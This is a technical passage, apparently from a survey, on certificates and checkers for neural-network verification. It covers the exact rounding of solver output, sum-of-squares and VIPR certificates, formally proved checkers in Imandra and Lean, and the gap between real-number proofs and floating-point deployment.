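Current proof tools could cover only part of the competition. Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks in the regular track, including vision transformers and networks with sigmoids. Picid and the APTP checker support only ReLU networks, and the APTP checker does not yet handle residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Time is also a problem because the competition allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, while single-core Picid averaged 256 seconds on the UNSAT queries that every method solved, plus 173 seconds for checking.

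The organizers would also have to choose a proof format. All the regular benchmarks now come in VNN-LIB 2.0, a version of the query language with a formal grammar, but proofs have no equivalent standard. If the organizers accepted both APTP and Alethe, they would have to decide whether a proof whose leaves Gurobi re-solved in floating point should count as much as one that Carcara checked in exact arithmetic.

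## Turning floating-point solutions into exact certificates

A checker that works in exact arithmetic needs exact fractions, but most solvers return floating-point numbers with small errors. Because of these errors, the two sides of a certificate's identity may not be exactly equal. If their coefficients of x² differ by 10⁻⁸, for example, the sides differ by 1 at x = 10,000 and by more beyond that. On a bounded region the difference stays small, so we can often repair the certificate by loosening the bound slightly.

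### Repairing a linear certificate

Suppose a solver returned slightly wrong multipliers for the proof that y ≤ 3/4 in the two-neuron network. (The errors here are much larger than usual, to keep the numbers readable.)

| Inequality | Exact multiplier | Returned | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)/2 − a1 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| a2 ≥ 0 | 1/2 | 0.5001 | 0.5001 |
| a2 − x + 1/2 ≥ 0 | 1/2 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 |
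| a1 ≥ 0 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0 |

We first replace the negative multiplier with 0, because a negative multiplier reverses its inequality. For example, a multiplier of −1 on a1 ≥ 0 alone would "prove" that y ≤ y − a1 = −a2 ≤ 0, which is false. We then read the decimals as fractions and add everything up exactly:

y ≤ 0.74985 + 0.00015x + 0.0001·a1 − 0.0001·a2.

With the exact multipliers, the last three terms would have cancelled. Since x ≤ 1, a1 ≤ 1 and a2 ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at most 0.7501. The repair loosens the bound by 0.0001, and the new bound is valid by weak duality.

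Gokavarapu describes a stricter checker that accepts multipliers only if the weighted sum reproduces the target inequality exactly. To satisfy it, we turn the leftover terms into multipliers: 0.00015 on 1 − x ≥ 0, 0.0001 on 1 − a1 ≥ 0, and another 0.0001 on a2 ≥ 0. The sum is then exactly 0.7501 − y.

A claim with no margin needs the exact multipliers. For a linear program with rational data, some optimal set of multipliers is rational, because it solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. We can therefore use the solver's output only to identify which multipliers are not close to 0, and then solve for those exactly. In the example, the coefficients of a1, x and a2 must cancel, which gives λ1 = 1, λ3 = λ1/2 and λ2 + λ3 = 1. The solution is λ1 = 1 and λ2 = λ3 = 1/2, and the bound is again 3/4.

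The entries of Marabou's Farkas vectors can have either sign, so they need no clipping. A rounding error invalidates a vector only if it eliminates the contradiction's margin, which probably happened at the 77 leaves that Marabou's checker rejected.

### Rounding a Gram matrix

The exact solution of a semidefinite program is usually irrational and can be impossible to write down. Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, cite a typical program with a 20 × 20 matrix and 105 constraints. Its optimal solution has algebraic degree about 1.67 × 10⁴¹, so we would need polynomials of that degree to define its entries. Their method instead looks for a rational matrix near the numerical solution.

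The polynomial x⁴ − x² + 1 shows how this works. Its Gram matrices have the rows

(1, 0, −c),  (0, 2c − 1, 0),  (−c, 0, 1),

with c between 1/2 and 1. An interior-point solver with no objective heads for the middle of the allowed set, which here means c = (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.7676. To turn its output into a certificate, we take three steps.

1. **Round.** To one decimal place, the corner entries become −0.8 and the middle entry 0.5. The coefficient of x² is then 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −1.1 instead of −1.
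2. **Project.** Three entries contribute to x², so we add a third of the missing 0.1 to each. The corners become −23/30 and the middle entry 8/15, and the coefficient is exactly −1. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) uses the same kind of averaging because it changes the matrix as little as possible.
3. **Factor.** We write Q = LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. If every entry of D is positive, so is every eigenvalue of Q. This factorization needs no square roots, so all the numbers stay rational.

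Here D has the entries 1, 8/15 and 371/900, which gives the exact identity

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (1 − (23/30)x²)² + (8/15)x² + (371/900)x⁴.

The rounding was very coarse, but it worked because the solver's matrix was *positive definite*, meaning that all its eigenvalues were positive. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) states Peyrl and Parrilo's condition for success. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, and let δ be the distance from that matrix to the set of matrices that satisfy the coefficient equations. Rounding is safe if it moves the matrix by less than √(λ² − δ²). Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

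To see why, suppose rounding moves the matrix by τ. Projection removes any part of this move that violates the equations, so the remaining part has length at most τ and is parallel to the set of valid matrices. The correction of length δ is perpendicular to that set. By Pythagoras, the total change is at most √(τ² + δ²), and no eigenvalue can fall by more than that. In the example, λ is 0.232, δ is practically 0 and τ is 0.058.

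### Why tight bounds cause trouble

The method can fail when the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 0, because the smallest change may make that eigenvalue negative. The exact identity for y ≤ 1/2 is such a case:

p = 2p² + 2·a1·u + 2·a2·(a1 − x) − 2·a2·u − 2·a1·(a1 − x),

where p = 1/2 − y and u = a2 − x + 1/2. Suppose rounding changes the multiplier of a1·u from 2 to 2.01. To keep the identity exact, the Gram matrix must now represent 2p² − 0.01·a1·u. But at x = 0, a1 = 1, a2 = 1/2, this polynomial equals −0.01, so it is not a sum of squares. Changing the multiplier to 1.99 fails too, at x = 2 with the same a1 and a2.

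No other certificate for this claim can have a positive definite Gram matrix either. When x is 1/2 or 1, p is 0 and every term of the certificate is nonnegative, so every term must be 0. But if Q is positive definite, vᵀQv is positive, because v = (1, x, a1, a2) is never the zero vector.

Whenever a solver minimizes the bound B, the Gram matrix at the optimum is also singular. If it were positive definite, we could subtract a small amount from its constant entry and get a certificate for a smaller B. A common remedy is to solve the problem again with B fixed slightly above the optimum and no objective. For y ≤ 0.51, certificates with positive definite Gram matrices exist, so rounding works if the solver's answer is accurate enough.

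Monniaux and Corbineau (2011), in *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, keep the tight bound and shrink the search space instead. If every valid Gram matrix Q sends the same nonzero vector w to 0, the numerical solution sends w almost to 0. They use lattice reduction, which finds short integer vectors, to guess w exactly. They then add the constraint Qw = 0, solve the smaller problem and repeat. Once the solution set has the same dimension as the search space, ordinary rounding works.

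For y ≤ 1/2, the vectors are (2, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 1), which are multiples of v at x = 1/2 and x = 1. Imposing both conditions leaves only quadratic expressions in p and a1 − x, so Q has three unknowns instead of ten.

A wrong guess can make the method miss a certificate, but it cannot produce a false one because the last step checks the result exactly. John Harrison sent Monniaux and Corbineau 14 problems that his earlier tool of this kind could not solve, and they found certificates for all of them, though some took up megabytes. In other boundary cases no rational certificate exists. Claus Scheiderer constructed polynomials with rational coefficients that can be written as sums of squares only if the squared polynomials may have irrational coefficients.

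### Loosening the bound to cover the errors

If we don't need the tightest bound, we can keep the solver's Gram matrix and add its errors to B. Suppose a solver returned a certificate for y ≤ 1/2 in which, after clipping,

- the coefficients on the two sides of the identity differ by at most ρ;
- the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least −η.

To confirm the second condition, the checker computes an exact LDLᵀ factorization of Q + ηI, where I is the identity matrix. If the factorization shows a negative eigenvalue, the checker tries a larger η.

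As before, the negative eigenvalue costs at most η times the largest value of vᵀv. The tighter limit a2 ≤ 1/2 lowers that value from 21/4 to 13/4. For the coefficient errors, we add up the largest absolute values of the ten monomials 1, x, a1, a2, x², a1², a2², x·a1, x·a2 and a1·a2:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 31/4.

Together these give

y ≤ 1/2 + (31/4)ρ + (13/4)η.

If ρ and η are both 10⁻⁸, the proved bound is 0.50000011. *Lower Bounds for the Shadiness Constant of Finite-Dimensional Normed Spaces* (2025) also uses known limits on the variables, in this case to get an exact proof that a system of polynomial constraints has no solution.

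The correction can be much larger for a bigger network. With 1,000 neurons whose outputs can reach 10, a level-1 identity has 501,501 coefficients, and an error of 10⁻⁸ in each could require a correction of about 0.5. Recomputing the Gram matrix from the identity first, which is possible at level 1, is better because the correction then depends only on the smallest eigenvalue. Since vᵀv is at most about 100,000, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ requires a correction of about 0.001.

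Another method sets aside some room for errors before solving. *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) compares it with Peyrl and Parrilo's. From x⁴ − x² + 1, for example, we subtract 0.1(1 + x² + x⁴) and look for an approximate sum of squares for the rest. One candidate is (0.95 − 0.9x²)² + 0.6x² + 0.09x⁴, which is off by −0.0025 in the constant term and 0.01 in the x² term. The part we set aside absorbs both errors:

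x⁴ − x² + 1 = (0.95 − 0.9x²)² + 0.6x² + 0.09x⁴ + 0.0975 + 0.11x² + 0.1x⁴.

This identity is exact, and finding it requires neither a projection nor an exact factorization. The Maple package RealCertify uses this method. Like rounding and projection, it needs a polynomial that remains a sum of squares after any sufficiently small change to its coefficients.

### Sum-of-squares checkers in proof assistants

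Proof assistants are interactive theorem provers with a small core that checks every step. Harrison (2007), in *Verifying Nonlinear Real Formulas via Sums of Squares*, describes a tool for one of them, HOL Light. An external solver searches for the certificate, the tool rounds it to fractions, and HOL Light checks the resulting identity. One of Harrison's examples proves that b² − 4ac ≥ 0 whenever the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution x:

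b² − 4ac = (2ax + b)² − 4a(ax² + bx + c).

Harrison found the approach much more efficient than general algorithms for the real numbers, but rounding failed on some tight inequalities. Numerical problems also arose with polynomials whose coefficients had 60 to 200 bits, more than the 53 bits of precision in ordinary floating-point numbers.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a similar tool by Chaieb and Meyer, in *HOL/Library/Sum_of_Squares/sum_of_squares.ML*. The tool can also read a stored certificate, so repeating a proof does not require the solver. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) produces proofs for Lean, using projection when the Gram matrix has full rank and a separate method otherwise.

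All these tools check exact fractions. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) avoids long fractions with ValidSDP, a tool for the proof assistant Coq. Suppose the solver's Gram matrix Q has s rows and produces coefficients that are off by at most δ. Some matrix Q + E then satisfies the equations exactly, with every entry of E between −δ and δ. Such an E can lower an eigenvalue by at most sδ, so the checker only has to show that Q − sδI has no negative eigenvalue and does not have to compute E.

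It does this with a Cholesky factorization, a close relative of LDLᵀ that uses square roots, in floating-point arithmetic. Siegfried Rump proved that if the factorization succeeds after we subtract a further small number from the diagonal, the original matrix is positive definite despite the rounding errors. For 1,000 rows and δ = 10⁻⁸, sδ is 10⁻⁵ and Rump's extra number is typically below 10⁻¹⁰. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved the whole method correct in Coq.

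Several tools were compared on 42 problems with a time limit of 900 seconds. The table shows how many problems ValidSDP and Monniaux and Corbineau's method each solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | ValidSDP | Monniaux and Corbineau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on polynomials over boxes | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Inequalities from the proof of the Kepler conjecture | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Rules that a program's variables always obey | 18 | 7 | 1 |

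ValidSDP's lead comes almost entirely from the last row, where the polynomials have degrees of up to 30. At least three of the 18 claims in that row are false. The last column counts certificates that were found but not checked in Coq, so it favours the older method. But ValidSDP generally cannot prove an inequality that has no margin. For the two-neuron network, it could at best prove y ≤ 0.51, not y ≤ 1/2.

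Running the check inside Coq typically made the whole process 10 to 50 times slower than running it outside, mainly because Coq had to simulate floating-point arithmetic. Coq has supported the processor's own floating-point numbers since 2019, and Martin-Dorel's *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq* describes a version of ValidSDP that uses them.

None of these benchmarks contains a neural network, but ValidSDP accepts polynomial inequalities as assumptions, which is enough to express the ReLU encoding. The main obstacle would be the size of the Gram matrix.

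### VIPR certificates for mixed-integer programs

The APTP checker relies on Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program at every leaf. A certificate for each of these programs would remove the need to trust Gurobi. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) presents a format for such certificates, called VIPR. A VIPR certificate represents a branch-and-bound tree as a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of a few rules.

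For the two-neuron network and the query y ≥ 0.51, let t be 0 or 1 depending on whether the first neuron is inactive or active. The proof needs five constraints:

C1: a1 ≤ t,
C2: a1 ≤ x + 1 − t,
C3: a2 ≥ 0,
C4: a2 ≥ x − 1/2,
C5: a1 − a2 ≥ 0.51.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | t ≤ 0 | assumption | A1 |
| D1 | 0 ≥ 0.51 | add C1, C3, C5 and A1 | A1 |
| A2 | t ≥ 1 | assumption | A2 |
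| D2 | 0 ≥ 0.01 | add C2, C4, C5 and A2 | A2 |
| D3 | contradiction | combine D1 and D2 | nothing |

The last rule is called *unsplitting*. Since t is a whole number, A1 or A2 must hold, and both lead to a contradiction.

VIPR also has a rounding rule for whole numbers, which shortens this proof. Adding C1, C3 and C5 gives t ≥ 0.51, and since t is a whole number, t ≥ 1. This contradicts C2, C4 and C5 taken together, so no split is necessary.

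Cheung and colleagues extended an exact version of the solver SCIP to write these certificates, and wrote a checker that uses only exact fractions. On 107 test problems, with limits of one hour and 10 GB per certificate, SCIP solved 77 without certificates and 53 with them. The table gives averages for the problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates.

| Test set | Solved by both | Solving, no certificate | Solving and writing | Checking | Certificate size |
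|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39 | 23 s | 48 s | 12 s | 34 MB |
| Numerically difficult | 13 | 23 s | 41 s | 5 s | 15 MB |

The sizes were measured after a separate program removed unnecessary statements from the certificates. In one extreme case, it reduced a certificate from 10 GB to 8 kB. Part of the slowdown arose because only two of SCIP's methods for computing bounds could write certificates. On the 39 easy problems, writing the files took only about 7% of the solving time.

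The test problems came from general optimization libraries, so they are weak evidence about the programs at a verifier's leaves. Those programs can have hundreds of unstable neurons, and either SCIP would have to solve them exactly or Gurobi would have to write VIPR certificates. The certificate also covers only the program written in its file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns, so a checker for networks would have to confirm that this program matches the network and the leaf.

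### How long numbers slow the check

Exact arithmetic takes longer as the numbers get longer, and how quickly they grow depends on their denominators. Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so converting it to a fraction introduces no error. Adding 1,000 such fractions with the same denominator makes the numerator only about 10 bits longer, but adding 1,000 fractions with unrelated 30-bit denominators can produce a 30,000-bit denominator. For linear certificates, rounding all multipliers to the same power-of-two denominator before checking therefore helps.

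The factors of a Gram matrix are harder to keep short, because each step of an exact LDLᵀ factorization multiplies and divides the results of earlier steps. For polynomials in one variable, *Exact SOHS decompositions of trigonometric univariate polynomials with Gaussian coefficients* (2022) bounds the total length of the factors by a constant times b·s³ bits, where the matrix has s rows and b-bit entries. A 1,000-neuron network at level 1 gives a matrix with 1,001 rows. With 30-bit entries, b·s³ is then about 30 billion bits, or almost 4 GB.

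Even small problems can have long certificates. Motzkin's polynomial has a short certificate with four squares, but Monniaux and Corbineau's program found one with 21-digit numerators. Coq checked most of their certificates within a few seconds. Two took between five and eight minutes, and another was too large for Coq to read.

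## Checkers proved correct, and what remains trusted

With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and checkers can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and it came without a proof of correctness. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a second checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. This let them prove a theorem about the program they run rather than a mathematical model of it.

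### What the Imandra theorem guarantees

The checker receives a query in Marabou's internal form: a matrix A of linear equations, lower and upper bounds l and u for every variable, and a list C of the ReLUs. It also receives a proof tree T. The theorem states that

if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then no values of the variables satisfy the query.

The theorem does not guarantee that the checker accepts every correct certificate. A program that rejected every certificate would also satisfy the theorem, so only experiments can show that the checker is useful.

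The proof goes by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the checker takes the weights of the equations from the Farkas vector and works out nonnegative weights for the bounds. It accepts the leaf if the weighted sum has no variables left and a negative constant. For the claim y < 0.51 about the two-neuron network, the inactive leaf gives

(a1 − a2 − y) + (0 − a1) + a2 + (y − 0.51) = −0.51.

A solution would make the first bracket 0 and the other three terms nonnegative, so the sum could not be negative. The Imandra proof of this half of Farkas' lemma takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas. Soundness does not depend on the other half, which guarantees that a suitable vector always exists.

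At a split, every solution of the parent case must satisfy the bounds of at least one child case. The extra variable d = a − z keeps the proof of this short. If z < 0, then a = 0 and the solution belongs to the inactive child. If z ≥ 0, then d = 0 and it belongs to the active child. The checker also confirms that z, a and d all come from the same ReLU in C. Without that check, a certificate could split on three unrelated variables and miss solutions that satisfy neither child's bounds.

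Desmartin and colleagues implemented Marabou's lemmas, the deductions that use the ReLU itself, but have not yet proved that part of the checker sound, so the theorem does not cover it. They switched the lemmas off for their experiments, although Marabou needs them for larger queries.

The other gap is in the query, whose bounds l and u include ranges for the hidden neurons. Marabou computes these ranges by propagating the input region forward, and the theorem takes them as given. If a bug recorded 1/4 as the first neuron's upper bound, as in the earlier example, the checker would accept a certificate for the false claim y < 0.3. The theorem would still hold, because the query with that wrong bound has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates for propagation steps as well, which would let a checker confirm such ranges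 in exact arithmetic.

### The price of exact arithmetic

Imandra's real numbers have unlimited precision, so the checker makes no rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) describe an early version in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. Imandra translates the checker into ordinary OCaml code, a standard compiler optimizes it, and the Zarith library does the arithmetic. On ACAS Xu proofs this version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, but every check finished within 40 minutes.

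The 2025 experiments used two smaller networks. The table gives average times.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Marabou solves | C++ checks | Imandra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took almost five times as long as solving. It was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic and from storing vectors as plain lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. Both checkers accepted every proof, so exact arithmetic never changed the verdict in this experiment. The experiment also left out proofs larger than 5 MB, where rounding errors would have had more chances to affect the result.

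The APTP checker handles far larger networks, but its correctness is supported only by an argument by hand and the CrossHair test of a simplified version without Gurobi. CrossHair explores execution paths only within limits, so it can find bugs but cannot prove that there are none.

### A network defined inside Lean

The Imandra theorem is about a matrix already extracted from the network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents the network itself in Lean as a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical definition, so a Lean theorem can be about the network's output.

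Lean checks a certificate of ranges by going through the graph in order and recomputing each node's range from the ranges of its inputs. The certificate's range for a node must contain the recomputed one. In the two-neuron network, x − 1/2 lies in [−3/2, 1/2], so Lean computes [0, 1/2] for a2. It would accept [0, 0.6] and reject [0, 0.4]. George and colleagues proved that ranges that satisfy this condition at every node contain the network's true values. The proof covers a limited set of operations.

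Ranges alone prove only y ≤ 1 here. For tighter bounds, TorchLean also reads α,β-CROWN-style certificates, which contain linear bounds and the slopes α. Lean recomputes these too and requires the stored and recomputed versions to match after rounding to a fixed grid. This check is slightly weaker than the one-sided rule, because a stored bound that is too tight by less than the grid spacing can still match.

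A certificate may mark a neuron as active or inactive only if the neuron's range already shows this, so a proof by cases has to split the input region. That is enough for the two-neuron network, where splitting the input range at 0 proves y ≤ 1/2. But a β-CROWN proof that splits on neurons deep in a network would generally not fit this format.

The networks are still small. One, a linear classifier of digits with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. The checker certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 per input, taking 0.032 milliseconds each on average. This is an easy case because a linear classifier has no ReLUs. On 30 competition-style queries about fully connected digit classifiers, Lean's range propagation proved none and its version of CROWN proved six. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but those count as TorchLean results only once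 Lean has replayed the certificates.

For speed, Lean checked these 30 queries using its built-in floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, cannot verify calculations with these numbers. Each acceptance is therefore the result of running a program, not a proof checked by the kernel, and rounding errors could in principle affect it.

*Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026), a geometry paper, uses a stricter method. Search programs produce rational certificates, and Lean's kernel evaluates every check itself, so readers need not trust Lean's compiler or the search programs. The drawback is size, since the proof of one of the paper's two bounds needed 24,287 generated Lean files.

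### Proving the verifier's rules instead

A verifier's answers need no certificates if every rule it applies is sound for every network and its code follows those rules. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automatically checks whether such rules are sound. The user writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow. Describing DeepPoly, a bound propagation method closely related to CROWN, takes 20 lines.

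For each kind of operation, ProveSound has to show that correct bounds on the inputs lead to correct bounds on the output. Suppose someone forgot the constant in the upper edge of the triangle and wrote a ≤ uz/(u − l). ProveSound would use a solver for logical formulas to search for values with l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u that violate this bound. The values l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1 violate it, because a = 1 but the bound is 1/2. For the correct edge, the solver proves that no such values exist, and this one proof covers every unstable ReLU in every network.

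Rules that substitute bounds backwards through the layers are harder to prove correct, because the number and shape of the layers are unknown. ProveSound handles them with a *symbolic network*, which stands for any part of any network where the rule could apply.

These proofs cover the mathematics but not the software. Singh and colleagues consider the libraries that implement such methods, including the one behind α,β-CROWN, too large and intricate for current program verifiers. Marabou's false vision-transformer results in 2023 came from how it used an external solver, so proving its rules correct would not have revealed the error.

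The code of a simpler verifier can itself be proved correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a verifier of fully connected ReLU networks, using the program verifier Dafny. The verifier builds on a training method for networks that are robust everywhere, which avoids a separate symbolic analysis for each input.

Proving code correct used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which greatly reduces the human work required. Certificate checkers are also short programs, so the work of proving one correct is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. However, a proof of the APTP checker would still not cover Gurobi.

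### What an accepted certificate still depends on

Suppose a checker with a complete soundness proof accepts a certificate. The user still relies on several other things.

ONNX, the network's file format, has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence. Two programs could interpret the same file differently without either contradicting the documentation. TorchLean defines its operations precisely, but a Python script outside Lean translates the ONNX file into TorchLean's format.

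*The property file.* The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers for several programming languages, but not every tool uses them. Agate's parser, for instance, did not support strict inequalities when its developer entered it in the 2026 competition. If a parser read y ≥ 1/2 as y > 1/2, the false claim that y < 1/2 would get a valid certificate, because no input gives y > 1/2.

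Marabou's certificates do not cover preprocessing. In the Imandra experiments, Marabou solved some queries during preprocessing and produced no proof for them.

The APTP checker relies on Gurobi at every leaf, and Marabou's C++ checker relies on cvc5 for the leaves it rejects. The Imandra checker needs no external solver.

The Imandra result depends on the correctness of Imandra's prover, the translation to OCaml, the OCaml compiler and Zarith. These are general-purpose tools, so their bugs are more likely to be found than bugs in a checker with few users.

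*The property itself.* A certificate cannot show that the property is the one that matters. For some control systems, a separate proof can. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the example of a car that a neural network steers in a crosswind. The goal is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. They prove that it is enough for the network's output f to satisfy

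|f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25,

where s and s′ are the current and previous sensor readings. A verifier can prove this inequality for a particular network. Their framework, Vehicle, exports the same written property to the verifier and to four proof assistants, so the two halves of the argument cannot drift apart. The user then has to judge only whether the model of the car and the wind is realistic.

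No comparable argument exists for image classifiers, because nobody can state precisely which images the network will receive. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verification usually covers a small region around each known example instead, and that a certificate for those regions does not apply to images outside them.

### Real numbers and deployed arithmetic

The proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation, usually to 32-bit floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits. Exact arithmetic in the checker does not account for this rounding. It only makes the proof about real numbers more reliable.

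A small change to the two-neuron network shows how far apart the two can be. Let b = ReLU(x + 10⁸), and define a new output

y′ = y + x + 10⁸ − b.

The term x can reach the output as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1] we have b = x + 10⁸, so y′ = y, and an exact checker would correctly accept a certificate for y′ ≤ 1/2. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the computer rounds b to 10⁸ for every x in the region. At x = 1 the true value of y′ is 1/2, but a computer that evaluates 10⁸ − b first gets 0 and outputs 3/2. One that adds from left to right rounds 3/2 + 10⁸ to 10⁸ and outputs 0.

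Ordinary networks do not have weights like these, and their rounding errors are much smaller. But an attacker can search for inputs where small errors matter. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that numerical errors can be used to refute robustness claims. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity extended the criticism to deployed networks in 2025. As George and colleagues summarize it, a verifier that is sound for the real-valued model is not automatically sound for the floating-point network in use.

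When a network is deployed, processors may also add numbers in a different order, combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding, or replace very small numbers with 0. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, fixes the results of basic arithmetic but largely leaves functions such as tanh to software libraries. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that both follow the standard.

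### Counterexamples within a tolerance

The same problem arises in judging counterexamples at VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so that two contradictory answers both counted as correct.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly in the stated region. The organizers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. If the output met the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had answered UNSAT was wrong. If the output met them only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its 10 points, but the organizers could not use its counterexample to penalize other tools.

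For the claim y ≤ 1/2, the input x = 3/4 gives y = 1/2, which does not violate the claim but is within the tolerance. A tool that returned this input would earn 10 points, as would a tool that answered UNSAT. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn full points, but a tool with a correct proof no longer loses 150 points when another tool returns a near miss.

The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. If ONNX Runtime computed y′ = 3/2 for the modified network at x = 1, that would be a valid counterexample, and a tool with a correct certificate for the real-valued network would lose 150 points. This verdict would be right for someone who deploys the network with ONNX Runtime. If the competition requires proofs, the organizers will have to decide which arithmetic the proofs should cover.

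### Leaving a margin, or reasoning about floating point

One remedy is to leave a margin for rounding error. If the computed output differs from the exact output y by at most E throughout the region, then a certificate for y ≤ B − E proves that the computed output is at most B.

In the two-neuron network, only the two subtractions can cause rounding errors. Their results have absolute values of at most 3/2 and 1, and rounding changes each result by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its value, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of it. So E is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, and together with the certificate for y ≤ 1/2, this proves that the computed output never exceeds 0.5000002.

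Larger networks need larger margins. When a neuron adds up n products, in any order, the error is at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this limit is about 0.006, and later layers can magnify the error. For the modified network with its 10⁸ terms, the formula gives a margin in the tens, which is too large for the method to prove anything useful but does prevent the false guarantee. George and colleagues prove rules of this kind in Lean. The rules use limits on the errors in an operation's inputs to limit the error in its output, and combine these limits over the whole graph.

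A margin cannot prove that the computed y is at most exactly 1/2, because that would require y ≤ 1/2 − E, which is false. A proof that uses the rules of floating-point arithmetic directly can:

- If x < 1/2, then x − 1/2 is negative and rounding cannot make it positive. So a2 = 0, and y = max(0, x) is below 1/2.
- If x is between 1/2 and 1, then x − 1/2 is itself a floating-point number, so the computer gets a2 exactly. The last subtraction then gives exactly 1/2.

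TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic for such proofs. George and colleagues proved that each basic operation in the model gives the correctly rounded real result, as long as no number becomes too large to represent. Running a network in this model is very slow. One step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the model.

Other work covers part of the problem. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The Dafny proof rules out harmful rounding in the certifier's own calculations but leaves some other floating-point issues open. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

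In TorchLean, a theorem about a deployed network has to include the hypothesis that the processor's additions, multiplications and ReLUs agree with the model. George and colleagues leave it to the user to prove or test this for each machine, including its rounding settings and the order in which it adds.

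## How certificates grow with the network, and how splits trade against algebra

A certificate is useful only if it is practical to find, store and check. Complexity theory gives strong reason to think that some true properties have no short certificate of any kind. Trained networks are often much easier to certify than the worst case, and the difficulty depends less on network size than one might expect.

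### Why some true properties probably have no short certificate

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses networks to encode a hard logic problem. Each instance starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" that must all hold at once. For v variables and c clauses, the following encoding has one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, the same number of neurons that Ladner and colleagues report for the benchmark.

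Each input represents a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one per clause, so y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs can also be fractions, and a second output, y2, rules these out. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of this function over all inputs, so y2 ≤ 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

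A verifier that looks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed violating input is easy to check and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

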